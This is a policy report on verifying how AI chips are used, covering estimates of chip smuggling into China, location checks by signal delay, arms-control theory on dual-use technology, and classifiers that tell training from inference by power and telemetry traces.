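Specialised chips sometimes show what a building is used for. If its machines can only mine bitcoin, it is either mining bitcoin or idle. AI chips are less specialised. Chips designed by Google or Amazon suggest who owns a data hall, and chips built for inference make a large training run there unlikely. But both companies rent their chips to outside customers, and Epoch notes that the data centres it covers may be used to experiment on, train and deploy models. Knowing the type of AI chip therefore rules out some workloads, but both civilian and military uses remain possible.

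A data centre's location inside an air base is much better evidence of military use. Suppose the odds that a site is military start at 1 to 20, and that a military site is 100 times as likely as a civilian one to stand inside a base. The odds become 5 to 1. The numbers are invented, but the objection is right in this case, because the argument applies only to signals that both kinds of use share. Location is less useful for showing that a site is civilian. How strongly the lack of a perimeter fence suggests that a commercial hall is civilian depends on how much of its computing the army keeps on its own land, which outsiders seldom know. Location on a base is also better evidence of who uses the computers than of what they are used for, since the park rangers' personnel files from the earlier example could be stored there too. Nor does it show whether the army has the exporter's permission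 for its chips.

Purchase records can identify who uses the chips when the owner is also the user. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, combines Chinese government records with trade and company data. It identifies several routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users, including purchases by universities. A tender from a military academy would be better evidence of a military user than any overhead photograph of the academy. When the owner is a cloud company, the same records identify the company but not its customers.

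Guards and fences are weak evidence of military use, because any operator would protect a site full of expensive chips. Epoch estimates the capital cost of a data centre at about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so the 100 MW site above would cost about $3.8 billion.

Several such clues together could indicate that a military user is very likely, if they come from separate sources. Most of that information would come from leases, tenders and land registers. Cooling equipment and power supply mainly indicate how much computing power a site has, which can still help an inspector with limited time decide which sites to visit first.

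### How many chips have gone missing

If permission depends on location, an exporter can find a breach without knowing how the chip is used. A chip licensed only for Malaysia is unauthorised in China, whatever it is running.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be roughly a third of the country's computing power, equivalent to eight of the 100 MW sites above.

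Epoch's researchers made the estimate in two ways. First, they added up the chips that indictments and news reports described as diverted or missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They then had to guess what share of all smuggling had come to light, and used a range of 10 to 80 per cent. Dividing 300,000 by those two rates gives 3 million and 375,000, so the result depends heavily on the guess. They also discounted for false allegations and for chips that never arrived. Second, they multiplied the number of dealers in China by how much each probably sold. The two medians were about 530,000 and 700,000.

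Other estimates are similar. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS method. *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) reports that senators were still pressing Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, on how many chips had gone to China when he testified in the Senate on 3 December 2026.

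Counting the chips on site can show that a company has fewer than it imported. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia's inventory of its sites found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000. The missing chips aren't necessarily in China, though, and Epoch treats the shortfall of about 50,000 as an allegation.

Smugglers can also deceive the people who count chips. In a 2026 indictment that Avellar describes, American prosecutors allege that men connected with the server maker Super Micro set up non-working replica servers, with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, in place of real ones already on their way to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar recommends that inspectors test whether the equipment runs and check its labels for tampering.

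### Locating a chip by signal delay

A cheaper way to check a chip's location is to time its responses. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a new random number each time, so nobody can prepare the response in advance. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server measures how long this takes.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the answer comes back after 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds for each direction, so the chip is at most

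200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km

from the landmark. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables bend and network equipment adds delay. Cheats can also add delay, but they can't make the signal travel faster than light. A quick answer therefore proves that whatever answered is near, while a slow answer proves very little.

A landmark in Singapore could help check the location of a chip licensed for southern Malaysia by timing its replies. A reply within 2 milliseconds puts the chip within 200 km. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A reply that takes 30 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen, or from Malaysia over a bad connection. Replies to several landmarks narrow the area further, because the chip must be within the maximum distance that each reply time allows.

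In IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal, Brass and Aarne say the method is much less precise than satellite navigation, but harder to fake and precise enough for export control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites their estimate that a network of several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million over several years.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published the most thorough assessment so far in October 2026. Tavenner (2026) interviews one of its authors, Jacob Feldgoise, about the work in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The team compared physical inspections, inspections by post, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation, which includes signal timing. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and signal timing met all four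 criteria. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing did.

CSET expects location checks to give investigators a lead when a chip responds from the wrong place or too slowly, and to make smugglers spend money on evading the checks. Feldgoise thinks the extra cost could deter some smugglers, but that nobody can know how many. He also recommends physical inspections to follow up on leads.

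Avellar's paper agrees on timing and rates it highly, but says it helps little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. The two studies seem to disagree about sending chips back for inspection. Avellar rates random requests to return a chip at short notice as highly effective, whereas CSET finds inspection by post insufficiently secure. Exporters haven't yet used return requests for this purpose, so there is little experience to show which view is right.

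Timing can locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to CSET, as reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal travels that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond, so even small network delays can distort the result. The method can't reliably tell nearby data centres apart, and it can't distinguish a retailer's hall from an army's next door.

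The check also depends on the chip's key staying secret. A smuggler might be able to tamper with a chip and copy its key to a machine in Malaysia, which would then answer promptly while the chip worked in Shenzhen. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their prototype re-identified up to 100 per cent of GPUs, but only in small-scale tests.

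CSET also says that signal timing can't show who is using a chip, which matters more as the trade moves from smuggling to renting. Epoch's smuggling estimate leaves out chips abroad that Chinese customers use over the internet. When Epoch published it in April 2026, American rules generally permitted such rentals. Since the Commerce Department's rule of 19 November, a data centre in Malaysia may need a licence to rent the same chips to the same customer, although the chips' location, cooling and power supply haven't changed.

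## Why arms control is hard when civilian and military uses look alike

Export conditions bind only states that need foreign chips. To limit a rival's military computing when the rival makes its own chips, a government would need an agreement and a way to check that the rival was keeping it. The outside of a data centre doesn't show what the chips are computing, so checking requires some kind of access, which spies could also use.

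### Enough access to catch cheating, but not to help an attacker

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) model a bargain between a state that might secretly arm and another that wants to prevent it. They find that an agreement must meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that monitoring catches cheating often enough that cheating isn't worthwhile. The security requirement is that monitoring doesn't reveal so much that the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting the information, in a war or an arms race, than by keeping the agreement.

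The transparency requirement is an inequality. Leaving out the model's discount for future gains, the first state complies if

[λ + t × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

Here λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, and t is the chance that monitoring detects a round that fails. S is what the two states gain from the agreement, and therefore the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off the first state would be with the new weapons than if it were caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. A successful round reveals the cheating, just as detection does, so the term in square brackets is the chance that the cheating state loses its reward.

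Suppose S is 15, G is 50 and k is 1. If λ is 0.2, the right side is 9 and the left side is 3 + 12t, so monitoring has to catch at least half of the failed attempts. If the state can convert civilian equipment faster and λ rises to 0.3, the right side becomes 14 and the left side 4.5 + 10.5t, so monitoring has to catch just over 90 per cent. If the access needed to catch more than 70 per cent would expose too many other secrets, the states can make a deal over the technology that is slower to convert but not over the faster one.

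Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in the arms talks between the world wars. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships without any inspections, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow its progress. The same powers never agreed to limit aircraft. A factory that made commercial planes could soon switch to bombers, so a limit would have needed inspectors, and the British Admiralty feared that inspectors would see how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

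The trade-off also makes it hard to interpret a government's refusal to admit inspectors. In the 1990s, the Iraqi office that concealed the country's weapons programmes also handled Saddam Hussein's personal security. Inspectors investigating the concealment would have learned about his security while the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. Iraq obstructed the inspectors even though it had suspended its programmes by 1996, and the United States took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Similarly, a government that kept inspectors out of a data centre might be hiding a military targeting system or protecting civilian data such as tax records.

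### Distinguishability and integration

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two variables to explain why the trade-off is harsher for some technologies than for others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, and it determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more unrelated secrets an inspector checking one weapon will see.

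They judge distinguishability by four attributes:

- **Physical properties:** whether the military version looks different, as a battleship differs from a cargo ship.
- **Development pathway:** whether making it takes different equipment or methods.
- **Deployment patterns:** whether armed forces keep and operate it in visibly different ways.
- **Speed of conversion:** how quickly a state could turn the civilian version into a military one.

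They judge integration by how many different jobs the technology does and how much each additional unit costs, since cheap technologies spread. They then rate both variables as high or low.

The dataset covers 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons in the industrial era. Because several changed category as they developed, it contains 29 cases.

| | Low integration | High integration |
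|---|---|---|
| **High distinguishability** | Few obstacles. Two cases: space technology until 1970 and long-range rockets after 1970. The superpowers reached agreements on both. | Inspections expose a lot, but states need few of them. Sixteen cases, including warships, aircraft and armoured vehicles. Many agreements, with restricted inspections or none. |
| **Low distinguishability** | Cheating is hard to detect, but states can tolerate inspections. Six cases. Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological technology; none on early firearms, early long-range rockets or hypersonic vehicles. | The "dead zone", where both problems are severe. Five cases: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. One agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. |

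The pattern fits the theory well, but the dead zone contains only five cases, and the same two researchers rated the technologies and interpreted the negotiations. They also say that technology is one influence among several. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that upheaval in domestic politics, such as a change of leader, can make rivals more willing to accept an agreement, sometimes one with intensive verification.

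Long-range rockets show that a technology's military and civilian uses can become easier to tell apart. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flights. By the early 1970s it was putting missiles in underground silos, while space rockets still stood on large open launch pads. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the first limits on strategic missiles followed. Coe and Vaynman credit these limits to better spy satellites, whereas Vaynman and Volpe say the rockets themselves had become easier to tell apart. Both changes probably helped, but the change in the rockets matters more for computing power because it came from how states chose to build and deploy the equipment.

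### How computing power scores

Vaynman and Volpe left computers out of their dataset because a computer is not a weapon by itself. Their online appendix gives quick ratings for some of the excluded technologies, and it rates both semiconductors and high-performance computers as low in distinguishability and high in integration. They add that including such technologies would have made their theory look better than it deserved, since states have had little reason to negotiate limits on them. They also expect military AI in general to fall in the dead zone. They don't score computing power attribute by attribute, so the scoring below is this report's application of their theory.

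Military and civilian computing are hard to tell apart physically, since a retailer and an army can run identical servers in neighbouring halls. A large data centre is easy to see, but an observer may still be unable to tell whether its use is military.

Civilian and military AI share most of their development and diverge only when somebody trains a general-purpose model further on military data. Switching computing power from civilian to military use is faster than converting almost anything else in the dataset. A navy has to add guns and armour to turn a merchant ship into a warship, but a server's operator only has to load another program.

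Deployment patterns are mixed, because some armies keep their computers on bases and others rent commercial ones. Governments could change this attribute more easily than any other. If armed forces moved all their AI work into separate buildings, as Moffet and Travers recommend for the protection of civilians, those buildings would be as recognisable as missile silos. Unlike missile launches, though, AI work can be done from ordinary commercial buildings, so an army that had publicly left the commercial cloud could go on renting servers there under another name. The overall score for distinguishability is therefore low.

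AI chips are highly integrated into both civilian and military work. Shops, hospitals and weather services use them, and armies use them for supplies, intelligence and targeting. Building a data centre is very expensive, but renting a single chip for an hour is not, so many organisations can use them. The largest training clusters are a partial exception, since few organisations can afford one.

### Nuclear plants and anti-satellite weapons

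Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are, in several respects, no easier to tell apart than those of computing power. The same enrichment plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, and a weapons programme can take the same steps as a civilian one until its last stage. In 1968 the US State Department concluded that the countries with the most advanced peaceful programmes would also be the closest to a weapon.

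The Non-Proliferation Treaty of that year let states without nuclear weapons keep using the shared technology. They could produce fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs, if they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify that its use was peaceful. An American official had explained in 1967 that intelligence agencies could often find a nuclear plant by themselves, but that "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine without inspection". Agencies today can likewise often find a data centre, but usually cannot determine what it is used for without inspection.

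According to Vaynman and Volpe, states accepted the inspectors because nuclear technology has a narrow set of uses. It makes electricity and bombs, usually in isolated places, so an inspector who sees all of a reactor learns very little about the country's tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal civil nuclear technology. They did not raise concerns about their wider defences, and they saw an advantage in showing Moscow that they were not secretly building a bomb. Other scholars explain the treaty by superpower pressure, or by the concessions that other states won in return for joining. Those accounts can explain why states signed, but they explain less well why states tolerated the inspections afterwards.

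During the 1970s, anti-satellite weapons became harder to tell apart from peaceful spacecraft, while satellites came into wider military and commercial use. In the 1960s, American intelligence could usually tell what a Soviet satellite was for, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without provisions for verifying the ban there. Spacecraft became more versatile in the following decade, and a vehicle that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Armed forces began to depend on satellites for navigation and targeting, and companies began to use them for communications and surveying.

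The United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons three times between 1978 and 1989 without reaching an agreement. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans replied that they would not use the Shuttle as a weapon, but they couldn't find a way for the Soviet side to verify this. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, because some spacecraft built for other purposes could attack satellites. It also said that the information inspectors would gain could create "an unacceptable risk".

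Bad relations between the superpowers probably don't explain their failure to agree on anti-satellite weapons, because they reached agreements on missiles in the same period. In June 1979 they signed the SALT II agreement on long-range missiles while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were making no progress. In 1987 they accepted detailed inspections for intermediate-range missiles but still could not agree about space. This is fairly good evidence that the technology mattered.

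Military use of computing power is hard to detect, as it is with nuclear plants, and inspections can expose secrets, as they can with satellites. An inspector with full access to a commercial data centre might see a bank's customer records, a developer's unreleased model and an intelligence agency's work in one visit. Inspectors can at least return to a data centre because, unlike a satellite, it stays in one place.

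After the First World War, Allied inspectors had to separate ordinary machinery from arms machinery in Germany, which could not refuse them. Many of 7,000 factories could make both civilian and military goods, and one firm, Rhein-Metall, produced artillery under cover of railway work. Coe and Vaynman cite British and French officials who thought the supervision succeeded, but it required repeated surprise visits, and a country that had not just lost a war would be unlikely to agree to those.

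Vaynman and Volpe conclude that states may do better to regulate how others use AI than what AI they possess. For example, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) suggest in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* rules on how autonomous naval vessels behave near other ships. People on those ships can see a breach without access to a data centre. But a victim can respond only after the harm is done, and outsiders cannot observe some important uses, such as AI in the command of nuclear forces.

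### When better monitoring means better spying

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that better technology can make agreement harder, even though it could also offer a way out of the dead zone by letting inspectors detect more while intruding less. In the paper's hypothetical example, the United States and China agree to declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of computation, but don't have to limit their training. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that are hard to falsify. A jointly run body would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for access if it found a discrepancy.

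To confirm that a run stayed below a computing threshold, a verification body might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same facts would indicate how quickly a country could mobilise computing power in a crisis, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. Even a series of figures for total computing use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. An analyst could combine these figures with satellite images and job advertisements, or store them until better AI could extract more from them.

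Daley describes a loop that follows from this.

1. The inspected state fears what an adversary could infer, so it restricts the data it provides.
2. With less data, the other side is less certain that the inspected state is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement at home use the uncertainty to demand stricter proof.
4. Stricter proof needs more access, which increases the original fear.

The third step has a precedent in the talks on a nuclear test ban. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Technical evidence alone could not settle how many were enough, because that depended on how much doubt each government would accept. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that required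 inspections.

Better monitoring doesn't always have this effect. Coe and Vaynman credit the missile agreements of the 1970s to spy satellites, which made it unnecessary to admit inspectors. Whether a new tool helps depends on how much better it detects cheating and how much else it reveals. Daley is right that AI increases both, but nobody has measured which effect would be larger for data centres.

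Daley's main remedy is "filterability". The monitoring system should separate the information inspectors need to judge compliance from the secrets around it. It should also let the inspected side verify what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on, so the inspected side doesn't have to trust their promise to ignore the rest. Daley also wants the two sides to test candidate systems together before their negotiating positions harden.

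The treaty on intermediate-range missiles contained something similar. The United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it could not accept them at its own factories. American officials devised a sensor for a Soviet plant that also made permitted missiles. It would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of the others.

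Filtering what inspectors report suits some rules on computing power better than others. There are proposals to confirm narrow facts, such as that a run used less than 10²⁵ FLOP, without disclosing the model or the data. It is much harder to confirm that a run had no military purpose without revealing secrets, because the evidence is itself secret. Daley accepts that filterability has yet to be shown to work against a determined state. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, which fall far short of verifying a treaty. No filter can stop an intelligence service from combining what the inspectors report with what it already knows.

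### Limits on chips and computation instead of military use

The pessimistic conclusion about arms control applies most clearly to an agreement that tries to separate military from civilian computing. Critics of that conclusion mostly propose regulating something easier to observe.

Some arguments rely on the size of the largest projects. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply the two variables to a hypothetical state project to build superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They argue that the project would be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI, which would put it in the most favourable cell of the table. Daley likewise calls a large training run a reasonably visible industrial event.

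Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on the project being separate from commercial AI. Today's most capable models come from companies that sell them to the public, and Daley notes that one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A government that wanted superintelligence could hide its project inside such a company or take over the company's model. Even if the argument is right, it covers one enormous project and leaves out the much smaller systems an army might use to plan supplies or choose targets.

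*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that governments may often be confident that their intelligence agencies can find every important military site, in which case nobody would need to check civilian chips. But the paper also says that some high-risk uses may not need a conspicuous site. A state could run them on rented servers, for example.

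Others would control the supply of chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, because they are physical objects from a complex and centralised supply chain. Lamberth and Scharre add that imperfect controls can still work, since a few smuggled chips are no use to somebody who needs thousands in one place. But if Epoch AI's estimate for China is roughly right, smugglers have since moved hundreds of thousands of chips, and smuggling would have to fall below that level for the controls to work.

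The comparison with uranium fails because few businesses need enriched uranium, so strict control of it costs the economy little, while strict control of AI chips would affect a large part of the economy. Supply controls also limit only who can acquire a chip, not how a lawful buyer later uses it. These controls may become less effective, too. Lamberth and Scharre point out that American export rules give equipment makers a reason to design products without American technology, and that both the United States and China were subsidising chip factories at home.

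An agreement can also limit the amount of computation, whatever its purpose. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missiles, because a ban on only the nuclear-armed ones would have been harder to verify. With a cap on training runs, the parties don't need to define "military", because they only have to check whether a run was permitted.

The cap also restricts civilian work, such as the translation company's training run. Coe and Vaynman give an extreme example in a footnote. The powers of the 1930s could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, which would have been much easier to verify than a ban on military ones, but they would have had to give up lorries and tractors. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes limits aimed at military applications to avoid this problem. It suggests, as a hypothesis for research,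 that the amount of computation may track risk more closely in those applications than in AI generally. But inspectors would then have to identify military systems, which is the difficulty the cap was supposed to remove.

A cap also loses its meaning as methods improve. Lamberth and Scharre cite a finding that the computation needed to reach a given accuracy at recognising images halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. At that rate, three years bring four halvings, and a result that once took 10²⁵ FLOP takes

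10²⁵ / 2⁴ ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

The parties would have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction would affect more civilian work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that developers can spread one large run over several smaller sites, so inspectors can't safely ignore a data centre just because it is too small for the whole run.

A cap on training also doesn't restrict what an army does with a finished model, and copies spread quickly. Open versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, appeared within 14 months. Daley points out that newer models can also gain abilities by computing for longer before they answer, without any new training run to declare.

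The parties could instead restrict the kind of computation a site can do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers limiting the speed of the connections between chips, so that a site could run finished models but not train large ones. It describes the idea as promising but with many drawbacks. Under this rule, an army could still use the site to run a targeting model trained elsewhere.

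## Telling kinds of computation apart by their physical traces

A verifier must be able to tell training from other work to enforce a cap on training runs or a rule that a site may only run finished models, even though neither rule mentions military use. Inspectors could do that by reading the code, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes, but an operator may have good reasons to keep its code secret. Workload classification instead uses physical measurements, such as the current a chip draws. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took these measurements with sensors built into the chips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a probe clamped round a chip's power cables. Both methods work well on ordinary jobs.

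### Why the traces differ

Training has two steps that inference lacks, the backward pass and the parameter update. The backward pass means training needs about three times as much arithmetic and energy per token as inference. An inference chip could draw the same power by processing three times as many tokens, so the timing of a chip's power draw is better evidence of training than the amount.

During the parameter update, the chip mostly moves numbers to and from memory and does little arithmetic, so its current dips briefly. Gargiulo and Kulp found that this dip distinguished training more than any other feature did. When many chips train one model together, they repeat a cycle about once a second in which they all calculate, then exchange results and wait for the slowest. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses published measurements in which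 calculation fills 55 to 80 per cent of each cycle and power falls by about 30 per cent while the chips synchronise. The exchanges also leave a regular pattern in the data traffic between chips.

Inference has two phases. In prompt processing, the chip reads the whole question at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then generates the answer one token at a time and spends much of that time fetching parameters from memory. A busy service adds and drops users' requests at every step, so its power draw usually varies without a regular rhythm.

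Training and inference also use memory differently. Training has to store a gradient for every parameter and keep the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass has used them. Inference can discard those results, though it stores a record of each conversation. Rendering and most simulations make little use of the circuits that AI chips have for multiplying large tables of numbers.

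No single measurement separates these kinds of work. Rahman and Tajdari tried one candidate, the number of calculations a chip does for each byte it fetches from memory. They measured 286 non-training set-ups on an H100, and 101 fell within the range typical of training. Some prompt processing matched training almost exactly on this measure. A verifier therefore has to look at how several measurements change over time.

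### How a classifier learns the patterns

Researchers run jobs of known kinds, record the measurements and cut the recordings into short windows. For each window they calculate features, such as the average power, how much the power varied and whether memory use grew. A program called a classifier then learns from these labelled examples which combinations of features go with which kind of work.

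Both 2026 studies use a random forest, which consists of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that the program learned from the examples. One tree might test whether the power varies by more than a tenth, and then whether it does so at regular intervals. The window's score is the share of trees that classify it as training. The verifier chooses the score at which to raise a flag. A lower threshold catches more training but also flags more work that isn't training.

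The test has to use jobs that were not in the classifier's training data. Two windows from the same job can be nearly identical, so training on one and testing on the other would make the classifier look more accurate than it is.

Much of this research began as a way to run shared supercomputers efficiently. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) published 3,430 labelled jobs from a cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The task was to identify which of 26 neural network designs each job used, from 60 seconds of readings by seven sensors on each GPU. Their best random forest was right 93.0 per cent of the time when given readings from the middle minute of a job. With readings from the first minute, the best method reached only 83.2 per cent, possibly because all jobs look alike while they load their data.

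*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* states that classifiers trained on data such as these identify AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. The labelled MIT jobs can't support that figure, because they were all AI training. They show that different designs leave different traces, but they can't be used to test whether a classifier can tell training from inference.

### Counters inside the chip and a probe outside it

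Rahman and Tajdari ran that test. They used nine counters that Nvidia's chips already report: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the link to the server. Reading them once a second doesn't noticeably slow the job. The study covers 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop GPU to Nvidia's B200 data-centre chip, with up to eight chips working together. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as simulation, rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

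On 30-second windows from unseen runs, the classifier was 98.2 per cent accurate. It flagged 98.9 per cent of the windows recorded during training (its recall) and 3.06 per cent of the other windows (its false-positive rate). Five-second windows gave almost the same accuracy.

Accuracy stayed above 99 per cent on a type of GPU new to the classifier. This tested new hardware more than new software, because other GPUs had run many of the same jobs. When the researchers held back each ordinary job in turn, accuracy averaged 97.6 per cent. But a classifier trained on only one consumer GPU was often wrong more than half the time on data-centre chips. The study also leaves out much of what real data centres do, including services that answer many users at once and training runs spread over many servers.

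Gargiulo and Kulp measured from the outside, using a probe that took ten million readings a second from the cables of a single H200 for five seconds at a time. The 930 ordinary recordings cover 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each running inference and three types of training, plus 25 non-AI jobs. On models it was not trained on, the classifier told inference, training and non-AI work apart with 97 per cent accuracy, compared with 55 per cent for always guessing "training". The very fast readings were mostly unnecessary, since accuracy was still 94.6 per cent at about 38,000 readings a second.

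The study's categories were narrow, though. "Inference" meant only prompt processing, and the non-AI jobs were small test programs for tasks such as sorting data or copying memory. Prompt processing is probably the part of inference that most resembles training, so telling the two apart is a demanding test. But the study has no recordings of text generation, which takes up much of a real chatbot's time.

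### What the verifier has to trust

All these results depend on the readings being genuine. Software reads the built-in counters, and whoever controls that software could report false values. A cloud provider checking on a tenant is well placed to get genuine readings, because the tenant controls its own programs but not the machine's underlying software. An inspector checking on the provider would need tamper-resistant counters and a secure way to receive their readings.

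The verifier can own an external probe, so the readings never pass through the operator's software. But the verifier then needs physical access to the server, a way to protect the probe and, in Gargiulo and Kulp's view, probably a continuous presence on site.

A power meter for a whole building would intrude less. Kimpson and colleagues tested this on simulated data centres in which one large job, either training or inference, used most of the power. Their program looks for the rhythm of training and follows it as it speeds up or slows down. With only two meter readings a second, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs in five-minute observations, with 1 per cent false alarms. But the researchers had no measurements from a real data centre, and they devised the inference part of the simulation themselves.

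The table compares what each method would need at the 100 MW site from the earlier example, with its 82,000 chips.

| Sensor | Tested on | What the verifier must trust | Sensors for 82,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in counters (Rahman and Tajdari) | Nine GPU types, up to eight chips together | The counters and everything that reads and reports them | None to add |
| Current probe (Gargiulo and Kulp) | One H200 | The probe and its seals | One per chip, or a random sample |
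| Building's power meter (Kimpson and colleagues) | Simulations | The meter and its seals | One, or a few |

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) considers the case in which the verifier can trust neither the server nor the chip. It proposes timing the chip's test calculations and memory access, since both timings change when other work competes for the same resources. The timings give statistical hints about how the chip is being used.

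### Why only one flag in four may be right

A false-positive rate of 3 per cent sounds low, but its effect depends on how rare training is. Suppose a verifier monitors 1,000 chips at a site that should only run finished models, and 10 of them are secretly training. With Rahman and Tajdari's rates, one 30-second window from each chip gives

- 10 × 0.989 ≈ 10 correct flags
- 990 × 0.0306 ≈ 30 false flags.

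Only about one flag in four is correct. Before a flag, the odds that a given chip is training are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. By Bayes' rule, a flag multiplies these odds by 0.989 / 0.0306 ≈ 32, which makes them about 1 to 3, or a one-in-four chance.

Rahman and Tajdari report that 97.4 per cent of their classifier's flags were correct, but most of their runs were training runs. A verifier who expects very few chips to be used for training should expect a much smaller share of the same classifier's flags to be correct.

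### Watching for longer

The verifier could wait for flags in two consecutive windows before acting. If errors were independent between windows, this would cut the false flags from 30 to about 1, since 990 × 0.0306² ≈ 0.9, and still catch nearly all of the 10 training chips.

A day has 2,880 such windows, however, so some innocent chips will be flagged in several consecutive windows by chance. Even if the rule required three flags in a row, about 76 of the 990 innocent chips would set off an alarm at some point during the day. Counting each chip's flags over the whole day works better, because an innocent chip would collect about 88 and a training chip about 2,850.

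Real errors may not be independent. The 30 false flags might come from 30 chips running the same harmless program, which happens to resemble training. The classifier would then make the same mistake in every window, and after a full day the verifier would still have 40 flagged chips, only 10 of them correctly flagged. If all 82,000 chips at a large site served the same chatbot, the classifier might be right about nearly all of them or wrong about nearly all.

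There is some evidence that errors cluster. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, ran a classifier of Gargiulo and Kulp's type continuously on one H200 and counted an alarm only when it flagged three of five successive windows. The classifier flagged about 1.5 per cent of windows during ordinary text generation. Independent errors at that rate would have caused an alarm less than once in eight hours, but there were three in 28 minutes. Part of this clustering arose because the windows overlapped, so one odd moment could affect several of them. There were no alarms during more than eight hours of idling.

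To monitor a whole building, Kimpson and colleagues give each five-minute window a number, which is above 1 if the trace looks like training and below 1 if it doesn't. They multiply these numbers together and raise an alarm when the product passes 1,000. This produced three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. Flagging each window separately, with a 1 per cent error rate, would have produced about three false alarms a day at every building.

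Errors could be more persistent in a real building. Bulk inference jobs can have a rhythm similar to training, and on one A100 the chip's power management left a regular ripple. The verifier could therefore set the alarm threshold using records from the same building, taken when nobody was training there.

### Unfamiliar and disguised work

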